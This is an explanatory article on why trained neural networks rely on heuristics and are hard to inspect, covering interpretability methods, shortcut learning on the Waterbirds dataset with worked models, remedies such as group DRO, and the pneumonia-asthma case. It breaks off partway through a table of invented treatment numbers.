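# Heuristic knowledge in trained neural networks and why it is hard to inspect

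## What heuristic and opaque knowledge mean in a neural network

An artificial neural network is a computer program that uses a large set of numbers, called weights, to turn an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output, such as a label or the next word. Programmers do not choose the weights. A training procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are mostly right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of networks, summarizes this as "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn". Whatever the network has learned is in the weights, and nobody has written it down in any other form. Much of this knowledge consists of heuristics, partial rules that give the right answer in most cases of some kind but not all. The knowledge is also opaque, meaning that a person can read every weight and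 still not learn why the network gives its answers.

### From examples to weights

The basic unit of a network is the neuron. It multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the activations of the previous layer as its inputs. The last layer produces a score, called a logit, for each possible answer, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. A network is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often its answers are right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct.

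Training needs a measure of error, the loss. For a network that chooses among several answers, the usual loss on one example is −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the right answer. A p of 0.9 costs about 0.1, and a p of 0.01 costs about 4.6. The aim of training is a low average loss over all N examples:

L(w) = (1/N) × (loss on example 1 + … + loss on example N)

Gradient descent lowers this average in small steps. At each step, the computer calculates the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes with each weight, and then moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss: new w = old w − η × gradient, where η is the step size. In practice, it estimates the gradient from a new small, random batch of examples at each step.

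A network with a single weight illustrates the procedure. Suppose it predicts w × x for an input x, the loss is the squared error, and the training examples pair 1 with 2 and 2 with 4. At w = 1, the average loss is 2.5 and the gradient is −5. With a learning rate of η = 0.1, the weight moves to 1.5 and the loss falls to 0.625. Further steps bring w close to 2. The network now doubles its input, though no line of the program contains an instruction to double it.

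Because the loss is an average, rare cases have little effect on training. Suppose 99 examples pair the input 1 with the output 2, and one example pairs it with 0. The average squared error is lowest at w = 1.98, so the exception moves the weight by only 0.02. A larger network can treat the exception separately if something in the input distinguishes it, but doing so lowers the average loss only slightly.

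### Algorithms, heuristics and memorised answers

One way to tell whether a positive whole number is divisible by three is to add up its digits, then the digits of the result, and so on until a single digit remains. If that digit is 3, 6 or 9, the number is divisible. This is an algorithm, a procedure that gives the right answer for every valid input, here numbers of any length. Another way is to memorise a list of numbers with their answers, such as 12 yes, 14 no and 51 yes. The list gives the right answer for every number on it, but no answer for a number that isn't, such as 1,347.

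A heuristic for whether a number is divisible by 3 might be to answer yes if every digit is 0, 3, 6 or 9, and no otherwise. This gives the right answer for 72 of the 90 two-digit numbers, or 80 per cent. Its exceptions, or disconfirming cases, are 12, 15, 18 and fifteen others. On three-digit numbers, it is right only 72 per cent of the time. A second partial rule, to answer yes whenever the digits add up to 9, corrects the answers for 18, 27, 45, 54, 72 and 81, which raises the two-digit score to 78 out of 90. Adding rules for digit sums of 3, 6, 12 and 15 raises it to 90. No test on two-digit numbers could then distinguish this collection of rules from an algorithm that works for every number, but a test on 489 could, because its digits add up to 21 and the rules would wrongly answer no.

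Researchers face the same difficulty with real networks. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can give identical outputs but compute them in radically different ways, with one relying on brittle shortcuts. These shortcuts are heuristics based on a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but not in general. The difference tends to appear only out of distribution, on inputs unlike most of the training examples.

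A network can also use more than one of these methods. In *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, Liu and Lu (2026) trained small networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113, but replaced up to 80 per cent of the training answers with random wrong ones. The networks memorised the wrong answers and became much less accurate on new sums, yet they had still learned the exact rule. In networks that learn this task, a neuron's weights form a wave when plotted against the input number. When Liu and Lu kept only the strongest wave in each neuron and discarded everything else, the network added new pairs almost perfectly. The discarded part still reproduced many of the memorised errors.

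Heuristics can store memorised answers. *Reason to Rote* (2025) examined language models that had learned addition from data containing some wrong answers, and traced the memorised errors to "outlier heuristics" in individual neurons. When the researchers restored those neurons' activations from earlier in training, before the model memorised the errors, most of the errors disappeared and accuracy on other sums returned to 100 per cent.

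### Two kinds of opacity

One of the network sizes Liu and Lu used has 1,025 neurons in the middle layer and about 350,000 weights. Anyone could print out the weights, but no line of the printout would correspond to the addition rule or to the memorised errors. Sorting the neurons into two groups does not help much either. Liu and Lu recovered less of the rule this way than with the wave method, because the rule and the errors are spread over the same neurons.

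In larger networks, a single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that people see as unrelated, so no single label fits it. A common explanation is that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons, so some concepts have to share neurons. Barez and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis, because neurons with several meanings can also arise even when there are enough neurons.

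Opacity and reliance on heuristics are separate properties. The digit rules above are heuristics that anyone can inspect, whereas the addition rule in Liu and Lu's networks is exact but took mathematical analysis to find.

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard distinguished two kinds of opacity in 2024. A network is inference-opaque when experts who inspect it cannot say why, in general, it produces a given output from a given input. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how, in general, the training data led to its weights. He illustrates the distinction with a doctor who diagnoses cancer. She can explain her diagnosis from the case in front of her, by pointing to a patch on the X-ray that looks like a tumour, or from past experience, by saying that earlier patients with the same symptoms had cancer.

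Søgaard then asked which properties of networks are enough to produce each kind. He considered five:

- size;
- the use of continuous values;
- nonlinear functions;
- internal variables with no meaning fixed in advance;
- incremental training, on small batches in a particular order.

He took a model that people already regard as transparent, such as a small decision tree (a chain of if-then questions), added one of the properties and checked whether the model became opaque.

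By this test, only size produces inference-opacity. If a simple classifier rates a short film review as positive, a person can explain that four favourable words outweighed two unfavourable ones. With thousands of words on each side, the arithmetic is no harder, but nobody can keep the explanation in mind. Only incremental training produces training-opacity. It does so even in a network with two weights, because their final values depend on the order in which the batches arrived, and normally nobody records that order. Søgaard exempts incremental procedures that reach the same result in any order. The other three properties produce neither kind of opacity.

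Søgaard acknowledges that he has not proved that size is the only source of inference-opacity, only that he found no small model that is inference-opaque. One might also object that he tests the properties one at a time, while networks have most of them at once. He replies that other kinds of model combine several of them, and people still regard small models of those kinds as transparent. If he is right, explaining a network means replacing it with something much smaller, and smaller replacements leave out more of the network's behaviour.

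### Probes, ablation and activation patching

Researchers have three main tools for finding out what happens between a network's input and output. The simplest is the probe, a small classifier trained to read some fact from the network's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) gives an example in which a network takes three numbers i, j and k, and its three internal units compute i + j, i + j + k, and k. The network outputs only the second unit's value. A probe can read i + j perfectly from the first unit, yet deleting that unit would not change the output. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) therefore recommends probes only as a source of hypotheses.

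Ablation means switching off part of a network, by setting its activations to zero or to their average, to see which answers change. A change shows that the output depends on that part, but not what the part computes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) warns that zeroing an activation can push the network far out of distribution and cause effects unrelated to the part's real role. A part may also look unimportant because other parts make up for its loss. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, compare this with work on zebra finches, in which silencing a certain brain region disrupts a bird's song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to the region recover.

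Activation patching is more selective. In an example from *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the experimenter runs a language model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its activations. The experimenter then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in", replaces one activation with its saved value, and checks whether the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris. Since the prompts differ only in the landmark, a shift shows that the activation carries information about the landmark, at least for prompts like these.

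The direction of the patch also matters. Copying an activation from a run that produces the right answer into one that doesn't tests whether the activation is sufficient to restore the answer, and patching in the opposite direction tests whether the original activation is necessary. If either of two parts can produce the right answer alone, restoring one repairs the answer, but breaking only one has no effect.

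Researchers use these tools to try to identify a circuit, the subset of a network's parts that carries out a given task. Measuring individual parts may not explain the whole correctly. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one part at a time generally cannot reveal whether its effect would stay the same if another part changed. This problem can be small in practice. In a well-known circuit in GPT-2 small, an early language model, they found that changing a second part typically shifted the effect of the first by only 2.62 per cent. The best evidence combines methods. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), patching should restore the behaviour, ablation should destroy it, and the result should carry over to new examples. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*,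 combined patching, probes and ablation to study how language models do arithmetic.

### World models

Some researchers suspect that networks build an internal model of whatever produces their data, rather than learning only a collection of rules about inputs and outputs. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, made this idea testable. In their example, the world is a living room, and a robot vacuum cleaner's network converts camera images of the room into motor commands. The network contains a world model if a simple function, such as a linear probe, can recover the robot's position on a floor plan from the network's activations. More formally, two routes from the room to the floor plan must give the same result. One is a direct and simple description of the room, and the other goes through the camera, the network's first layers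 and the probe.

This condition is too easy to meet on its own, so Li and colleagues add three others. The model counts as learned only if an equally simple function could not read the floor plan directly from the camera image. It is emergent only if such a function could not read the floor plan from the output, since otherwise the task itself would have required the network to represent it. It is causal only if it helps determine the network's output, which researchers can test by altering the representation and checking whether the output changes accordingly.

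Li and colleagues do not include accuracy among their conditions for having a world model. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and they see no use in saying that it has a model of the game. Their definition covers only the state of the world, while in wider use a world model also includes the rules by which one state leads to the next. A probe that recovers the state well but imperfectly is compatible with a network that combines a world model with assorted heuristics, which they think many networks may do.

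### The heuristics hypothesis

*(Maybe) A Bag of Heuristics is All There Is*, a 2024 post on the web forum LessWrong, proposes a bolder view. Under its heuristics hypothesis, a network is best described as a combination of many simple functions learned from the training data. The post uses "heuristic" broadly, for any local, simple and interpretable function, even one that never fails. One such function might strengthen the signal for "dog" when the signals for dog ears and a dog snout are both present. Another might look up "Paris" for the location of the Eiffel Tower. In this view, each layer contains many of these functions, later layers use their results, and the network handles new inputs by combining them in ways that did not occur in training. A network could still plan or have a world model, but the hypothesis implies that these would also consist of heuristics.

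The author says the hypothesis's main weakness is that an unlimited supply of simple functions can decompose almost anything, so some versions of the hypothesis are compatible with any result. The author responds that the decomposition should also be understandable to people, which experiments could refute. A commenter replied that simple parts do not guarantee an understandable decomposition, since logic gates are as simple as parts can be, yet a computer built from them is close to impossible to understand gate by gate. The author guesses that a network may use between a thousand and a million heuristics to produce a single output, and at the upper end of that range Søgaard's point about size fully applies.

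The commenter also suggested putting numbers on the claim to make it easier to test. For example, it could require that each heuristic depend on fewer than five earlier ones and influence fewer than five later ones, a condition that a network could fail to meet. The author preferred to wait for more experiments, but conceded that these will tend to favour the hypothesis because researchers can find simple rules in a network more easily than complicated structures.

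## How a bird classifier learns the background instead of the bird

Real datasets often contain shortcuts that nobody has noticed, so it is hard to measure how much a network depends on them. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) deliberately built a shortcut into a set of bird photographs. Their dataset, Waterbirds, is now a standard test case for shortcut learning.

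### The Waterbirds dataset

The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, from landbirds. Sagawa and colleagues cut each bird out of its original photograph and pasted it onto a water background (an ocean or lake) or a land background (a forest). In the training set, 95 per cent of the waterbirds are on water and 95 per cent of the landbirds are on land. Judging by the background alone is therefore a heuristic that is right for 95 per cent of the training images. About 240 of the 4,795 images are exceptions, and only 56 of those show a waterbird on land. Sorting the images by bird and background gives two majority groups that fit the heuristic and two minority groups of exceptions.

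In the test set, half of the birds of each kind appear on each background, which allows a reliable measure of accuracy in all four groups. The lowest of these four accuracies is the worst-group accuracy. A network that used only the background would have a worst-group accuracy near zero, even if its average accuracy were high on data like the training set.

Sagawa and colleagues took ResNet-50, an image network already trained on a large general collection of photographs, and trained it further on Waterbirds. After 300 passes through the training set, it classified every training image correctly. Its average accuracy on test images, weighted to match the mix of groups in the training set, was 97.3 per cent. Its worst-group accuracy was 60.0 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing.

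Later networks have the same weakness. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *An XAI-based Analysis of Shortcut Learning in Neural Networks*, trained five networks on Waterbirds, including two vision transformers, a newer design than ResNet. Worst-group accuracy ranged from 46 to 70 per cent. They also varied the share of exceptions in the training data of the smallest network, ResNet-18, with the following test accuracies:

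| Exceptions in training | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on land | Waterbirds on water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no shortcut) | 98% | 98% | 84% | 83% |
| 25% | 99% | 95% | 74% | 90% |
| 5% | 99% | 78% | 46% | 91% |
| 0% | 99% | 34% | 22% | 94% |

Accuracy on the minority groups falls steadily as exceptions become rarer, while accuracy on the majority groups hardly changes. In the last row, the network classified 99 per cent of landbirds on land as landbirds. If it had used only the background, it would have done the same with waterbirds on land and got only about 1 per cent of them right. It got 22 per cent right, so the bird must have had some influence on the output, even though the training data never required it.

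### One weight on the background

A model with a single weight shows how the shortcut gains its lead. Let the label y be +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let x be +1 for a water background and −1 for a land background. The two agree in 95 per cent of the images. The model gives "waterbird" the score w × x, and the logistic function σ(s) = 1/(1 + e^(−s)) turns the score into a probability. The probability of the right answer is then σ(w) for a majority image and 1 − σ(w) for an exception. With the usual loss of −log p, the average is

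L(w) = 0.95 × log(1 + e^(−w)) + 0.05 × log(1 + e^w)

If "pull" means the gradient with its sign reversed, then a positive pull makes w grow:

pull = 0.95 × (1 − σ(w)) − 0.05 × σ(w)

The first term comes from the majority and the second from the exceptions. At w = 0, the model gives every image a probability of one half, so each image pulls with the same strength, 0.5. The exceptions pull in the opposite direction, but the majority outnumbers them 19 to 1, so the net pull towards the shortcut is 0.475 − 0.025 = 0.45.

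| w | Pull of one majority image | Opposing pull of one exception | Net pull | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.23 |
| 2.94 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0 | 0.20 |

As w grows, the majority images pull less, because the model already gets them right with high confidence, and each exception pulls harder. The two sides balance when σ(w) = 0.95, or w = ln 19 ≈ 2.94. At that point, each exception pulls 19 times as hard as a majority image. The loss is 3.0 on each exception and 0.05 on each majority image, so the exceptions make up about three quarters of the remaining average loss of 0.20. The model gets every exception wrong, but it is perfectly calibrated on data like its training set, since it is always 95 per cent confident and is right 95 per cent of the time.

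*Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) derives a similar asymmetry in a more general model, for the growth of the margin (the score in favour of the right answer). This growth always slows down on majority examples. On exceptions, it can speed up if the shortcut is strong enough relative to the real feature, and otherwise it slows down less than on comparable majority examples.

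Suppose the model has a second weight, v, on a feature of the bird that always matches the label. At the start, the pull on v is 0.50, slightly more than the 0.45 on w, because no image pulls v the other way. If the bird were as easy to use as the background, v would therefore grow faster than w from the beginning. But if w has already reached 2.94 while v is still zero, the pull on v is only 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095. Learning the background first has removed about four fifths of the pull toward learning the bird, mostly by making the model confident on the majority images.

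### Learning the bird or memorising the exceptions

With only the background weight, the loss cannot fall below 0.20. A large network can bring the training loss close to zero either by learning to recognise the bird or by memorising each exception. Memorising is possible because every photograph contains details that no other training image shares, but only learning to recognise the bird improves accuracy on exceptions in the test set.

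Sagawa and colleagues' results point to a mixture of the two. After one pass through the training data, the network's worst-group accuracy was 7.1 per cent on training images and 6.7 per cent on test images, about what one would expect if the network relied almost entirely on the background. After 300 passes with the same settings, the figures were 100 per cent and 60.0 per cent. Memorisation alone would have barely changed the test figure, so the network must have learned a good deal about birds. But it had also fitted many of the training exceptions in a way that did not work on new ones.

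*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) hypothesises that large networks learn a shortcut instead of the real feature because training favours the solution that requires memorising the fewest examples. A network that relies on the shortcut has to memorise the examples where the shortcut fails, while a network that relies on the real feature has to memorise every example in which that feature is unclear. In the paper's simulations, the real feature was noisier than the shortcut, so relying on the shortcut required less memorisation.

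This applies less obviously to Waterbirds. A network that relied on the background would have about 240 images to memorise. When Le and colleagues trained ResNet-18 without a shortcut, it recognised 98 per cent of landbirds and about 84 per cent of waterbirds. At that accuracy, a network that relied on the bird would have about 250 images to memorise. The comparison is rough because it uses test accuracy to guess how many training images are unclear. Still, it shows no clear advantage for either solution, so something else probably leads the network to rely on the background.

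Two groups of researchers have looked for the memorised exceptions inside networks. In *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025), You, Dai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and ranked its channels, which are sets of neurons that share weights, by how strongly each group's loss depended on them. They set the top one, two or three channels to zero and measured training accuracy again. This shifted accuracy by up to 11.96 percentage points in the minority groups and by at most 2.15 points in the majority groups. The effect was similar when they ranked the channels by the size of their weights, which does not depend on the group. Test accuracy in the minority groups stayed relatively stable while training accuracy fell, as one would expect if the channels stored particular training images.

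There are reasons for caution, though. Before the ablation, this network had correctly classified only 47.8 per cent of the landbirds on water and 69.6 per cent of the waterbirds on land in training, so it had memorised far fewer exceptions than Sagawa and colleagues' network. Exceptions may also be closer to the point where the network's answer changes, in which case almost any damage would affect them more. When You and colleagues then trained the network to produce similar internal features with and without its most critical channels, worst-group accuracy rose by 16.87 points. But this method also gives extra weight to the hardest images, which could account for part of the gain.

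*FairDropout* (2025) has somewhat more specific evidence, from a ResNet-50 that classified hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs. Most blond people in it are women, so gender is a shortcut and blond men are the smallest group. For each of 100 minority images and 100 others, the researchers removed the most important neurons until the model's answer changed. Minority images needed fewer removals, which could again mean only that their answers were already closer to changing. However, removing the neurons that mattered for minority images reduced worst-group accuracy less than removing those that mattered for other images. A neuron that is critical for one minority image but matters little for minority images in general probably stores something about that photograph.

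### A theorem about which feature comes first

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, replaced the photographs with a task simple enough for a proof. Each input is a list of d numbers, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). Neither number alone helps predict the label, so the network has to combine them, much as it has to combine several parts of a picture to recognise a bird. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples. The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

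The network has one layer of neurons between input and output, and it receives a fresh batch of examples at every step. It therefore gains nothing by memorising individual examples, and the analysis can concentrate on the competition between the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar divide training into phases:

- **Phase Ia** is very short. Each neuron starts with a random weight on the shortcut and a random output weight. By the end of this phase, the two have the same sign in every neuron, so that all neurons favour the answer the shortcut indicates.
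- **Phase Ib** is longer, and the shortcut weights grow exponentially. The XOR weights grow at a similar percentage rate, but the fixed boost they receive at each step is smaller by a factor of about √d. They gain only from inputs on which they decide whether a neuron switches on, and the noise makes such inputs rare. By the end, the network's answer follows the shortcut on almost every input.
- **Phase II** takes up most of the training. The network is confident on the majority, so the shortcut grows more slowly, as in the one-weight model. The pull towards the XOR rule becomes exponentially weaker as the network's confidence increases.

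LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that at the end of this process, with high probability, accuracy is at least 1 − d^(−C) on the majority and at most d^(−C) on the minority, for some large constant C. As d grows, majority accuracy tends to 1 and minority accuracy tends to 0. This happens even though the network has seen enough examples to have learned the XOR rule if there had been no shortcut.

The proof requires the share of exceptions to shrink towards zero faster than 1/log d as d grows. The two-weight model helps show why. Once the shortcut is in place, the remaining pull towards the real feature is 2λ(1 − λ), which is 0.095 at λ = 0.05 but falls to zero as λ does. The condition applies to a series of ever larger problems, so it doesn't apply to Waterbirds, a single dataset with a fixed share of 5 per cent.

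LaBonte and Muthukumar's results for a constant share are more encouraging, but only preliminary. The shortcut weights first overshoot the balance point and then shrink, which weakens their influence on the XOR weights. In simulations with d = 100 and a large enough λ, several neurons began to learn the XOR rule after about 500 steps, and the network eventually classified both groups perfectly. The network still retained the shortcut, because its neurons had split into two separate subnetworks, one for the XOR rule and one for the shortcut.

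They also analysed a simplified version with a single neuron. With 5 per cent exceptions, the shortcut settles at a margin of ln 19, the same value as in the one-weight model. The XOR weight then grows exponentially at a rate of 2λ(1 − λ) × ln((1 − λ)/λ), or about 0.28, and eventually overtakes the shortcut. With 1 per cent exceptions, the rate is about 0.09, so the XOR weight takes roughly three times as long to overtake the shortcut.

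A constant supply of new exceptions gives the network time to learn the real feature. On Waterbirds, though, every pass repeats the same 240 or so exceptions. If the network memorises them before it has properly learned to recognise birds, the loss falls close to zero and almost no gradient is left for learning the real feature.

### Predictive features and available features

Under the two-weight model, the bird should have a slightly stronger initial pull than the background because it is the better guide to the label, yet the network learns the background first. To explain this, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, by Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, distinguishes a feature's predictivity, which is how often it indicates the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the network can extract it from the input.

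Researchers created artificial data with two features so that they could vary how well each feature predicted the label separately from how strong its signal was. One feature agreed with the label 90 per cent of the time. The other, a potential shortcut, agreed less often but had a stronger signal. When that signal was strong enough, networks relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and could even rely on it more than on the better feature. In one series of tests, where the shortcut agreed with the label 85 per cent of the time and had a signal 64 times as strong, deeper networks relied on it more than shallow ones did. Linear networks, which have no nonlinear function in their neurons, showed little bias towards the shortcut.

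The results carried over to images. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square whose colours indicated the label, and ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger shape. They then trained the same type of network on Waterbirds images, keeping the bird 99 per cent predictive while they varied how well the background predicted the label. As the background became more predictive, accuracy on images where the bird and background didn't match fell much further than it would for the best possible classifier. Accuracy recovered when they enlarged the birds or removed patches or colour from the background. The background has an advantage over the bird because it covers most of the picture, and a network can recognise a forest or a lake from almost any part of it.

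Hermann and colleagues also derived a formula for how predictivity and signal strength trade off in a wide two-layer network. It measures predictivity by μ, the average distance of the feature from the dividing line between the classes, in units of its spread. The network is more sensitive to the feature with the larger product of μ and signal strength. A bird feature that is right 99 per cent of the time has a μ of 2.33, and a background that is right 95 per cent of the time has a μ of 1.64, so the background outweighs the bird feature once the background's signal is about 1.4 times as strong. The derivation uses several approximations and gives the direction of the bias, not its size, so the figure of 1.4 is only an illustration.

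*Identifying Spurious Biases Early in Training through the Lens of Simplicity Bias* (2023) reaches a compatible result by counting images. In its simplified setting, the background increasingly determines the output for landbirds if (landbirds on land − waterbirds on land) × (strength of the background signal)² is much larger than (all landbirds) × (strength of the bird signal)². On Waterbirds, the difference in the first expression is about 3,460, slightly less than the total of about 3,700 landbirds, so the background can meet this condition only if its signal is stronger than the bird's.

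Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) argue in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* that availability has a lasting influence. If it affected only the speed of learning, longer training might remove the problem. They use the neural tangent kernel, which measures how much a training step on one input changes the output for another. In very wide networks, the kernel stays nearly constant during training, and the network's output can be split into patterns that it learns independently. Each pattern has an eigenvalue κ, and its error shrinks like e^(−ηκt) over time t, where η is the step size. Patterns with large eigenvalues are therefore the most available.

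Lim and colleagues worked out the eigenvalues for a linear network on data that form clusters, with large clusters for the majority groups and small ones for the exceptions. Patterns that point towards the large clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them first. They also have more influence on the output after training has finished. If the centres of the clusters lie at distance 1 from the origin in perpendicular directions, the final weight of a cluster's direction is

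weight = share of the data / (variance within clusters + share of the data)

Suppose two majority clusters each have 47.5 per cent of the data and two minority clusters each have 2.5 per cent. With a variance of 0.1, the majority directions get a weight of 0.83 and the minority directions 0.20. With no variance, every direction gets a weight of 1. This dependence on variance helps reconcile the result with that of Hermann and colleagues, who proved that linear networks have no availability bias but assumed very little variance.

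Earlier researchers had blamed shortcuts mainly on the logistic loss, which rewards a network for widening its margins even after it classifies every example correctly. Lim and colleagues show that the imbalance can persist when a penalty keeps the margins small, so widening margins cannot be the only cause.

The proofs cover linear networks, and the part about learning speed also assumes infinite width. To test the idea on a realistic network, Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and compared the true labels with "shortcut labels" that described what the network had learned. The shortcut labels were less predictive but more available. However, the researchers chose these labels by looking at the network's predictions, so one would expect the labels to match patterns it learns easily, which weakens the evidence. A cleaner test used handwritten digits with a small patch in the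 corner as the shortcut. The patch became more available as the researchers enlarged it from one pixel to seven by seven.

### What the remedies reveal

The most direct remedy is to give the exceptions more weight. In the one-weight model, if the exceptions count as much in total as the majority, the pull at w = 0 is zero and the shortcut never starts to grow. Sagawa and colleagues tried two versions on Waterbirds. One draws training images equally often from all four groups. The other, group distributionally robust optimization (group DRO), keeps increasing the weight of whichever groups have the highest loss. With the best settings they found for each method, the results were:

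| Training method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% |
| Equal sampling | 95.1% | 88.0% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% |

These gains depend on keeping the network from memorising the exceptions. On CelebA, group DRO with the usual settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1 per cent, the same as ordinary training. The network fitted the training images almost perfectly, so the loss was near zero in every group and giving some groups more weight made no difference. With a strong penalty on large weights, the network could no longer fit every image, and group DRO reached 86.7 per cent. The penalty does not help without the reweighting. On Waterbirds, it lowered the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training from 60.0 to 21.3 per cent, because a network that cannot fit every image misclassifies the exceptions first.

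Equal sampling can also fail. In a language task where a model could use words such as "never" as a shortcut for predicting contradiction, equal sampling lowered worst-group accuracy from 66.4 to 64.8 per cent, while group DRO raised it to 77.7 per cent.

Both versions need someone to identify the shortcut and label the groups, although the labels don't have to be perfect. When Sagawa and colleagues replaced gender in CelebA with whether the person wore lipstick, and added four irrelevant attributes, group DRO still reached 78.9 per cent. A method called Just Train Twice doesn't need group labels. It trains a network briefly, treats the examples the network gets wrong as likely exceptions, and trains again with more weight on them. This works because the network learns the shortcut before it learns the exceptions. After one pass, Sagawa and colleagues' network misclassified about 93 per cent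 of its worst training group, so its mistakes were a good guide to the exceptions. LaBonte and Muthukumar add that the first network must train at least until the end of Phase I, or its mistakes may have little to do with the shortcut.

Reweighting changes the whole network, so its success shows that the training data contain enough information to recognise the birds, but not that the ordinary network had already learned to recognise them. A method called deep feature reweighting tests this better. It retrains only the last layer, which turns the earlier layers' activations into an answer, using a set of images with equal numbers from each group. Because the earlier layers don't change, any improvement must come from information that was already in their activations.

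Le and colleagues tested it on skin photographs, in which a coloured patch appeared next to many benign growths and never next to malignant ones. Their ResNet-18 recognised only 37 per cent of malignant growths when the researchers added a patch to the image. Retraining the last layer raised this to 51 per cent, and first disconnecting the neurons that responded mainly to the patch raised it to 56 per cent. The network had thus learned more about malignant growths than its answers showed. The improvement came with a drop in accuracy on benign growths without a patch, from 92 to 81 per cent.

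The limited gain fits what Le and colleagues found in the neurons. Some responded mainly to the patch and some to the growth, but others switched between the two from image to image. New weights in the last layer can change how much a neuron affects the output, but cannot separate two kinds of information within it. The separate subnetworks in LaBonte and Muthukumar's simulations would be ideal for this method, since it could strengthen one and weaken the other. Real networks seem to be only partly separated in this way, and in the vision transformers Le and colleagues had more trouble finding neurons that responded only to the shortcut.

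A third remedy, taking larger steps in gradient descent, needs neither group labels nor a second round of training. Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, in *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, found that it made networks less dependent on shortcuts across many datasets and types of network. In one test, each image contained two digits. The left digit determined the label, and a brighter digit on the right agreed with it in 97.5 per cent of the training images. Networks trained with small steps tended to rely on the brighter digit, and those trained with large steps on the left one.

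Barsbey and colleagues attribute much of the effect to exceptions that the network gets wrong with high confidence. The one-weight model suggests how. If a large step carries w past the balance point to 5, each majority image has a pull of less than 0.01 and each exception a pull of almost 1. Together, the exceptions pull nearly eight times as hard as the majority, despite being outnumbered 19 to 1. The network then learns mostly from the images where the shortcut fails. Like reweighting, this can work only if the training data contain such images and their labels are informative, and records from practice don't always meet both conditions.

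## A pneumonia model whose records could not correct it

In the mid-1990s, a research project compared machine-learning methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to admit high-risk patients to hospital and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers decided against using them on patients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues explained why in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) and trained newer models on some of the same records.

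One of the project's other methods produced rules that people could read. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but according to one rule, pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying than other patients. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. If a hospital had used the rule to decide whom to send home, it would have withheld that treatment from them.

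### The records and the models

Caruana and colleagues used the records of 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 (about 11 per cent) died. Each record has 46 features, including age, asthma, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. They trained their models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352. They measured accuracy by the AUC, which is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

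| Model | AUC |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum of features) | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (decision trees trained in sequence) | 0.849 |
| Additive model (one curve per feature) | 0.854 |
| Additive model with some pairs of features | 0.858 |

The table has no neural network. Caruana and colleagues report that the networks of the 1990s beat logistic regression by about 0.02 in AUC on these records, and by 0.86 to 0.77 on another pneumonia dataset. But Tan, Caruana and colleagues later trained new networks on the 14,199 records, and the best had an AUC of only 0.822 (*Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, 2018). The two papers may have used different test patients, so the figures are not strictly comparable. A report from the original project, *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for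 predicting pneumonia mortality*, also found little difference between methods, with error rates within 1 per cent of each other.

### Why more records would not have helped

Treatment can reverse the apparent risk, as in this example with invented numbers. Suppose that with ordinary care, pneumonia kills 20 per cent of patients with asthma and 10 per cent of other patients. All the asthma patients receive intensive care, which lowers their risk to 5 per cent.

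| Patients | Number | Care received | Recorded deaths | Deaths with ordinary care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With asthma | 1,000 | Intensive | 50 (5%) | 200 (20%) |
| Without asthma | 10,000 | Ordinary | 1,000 (10%) | 1,000 (10%) |

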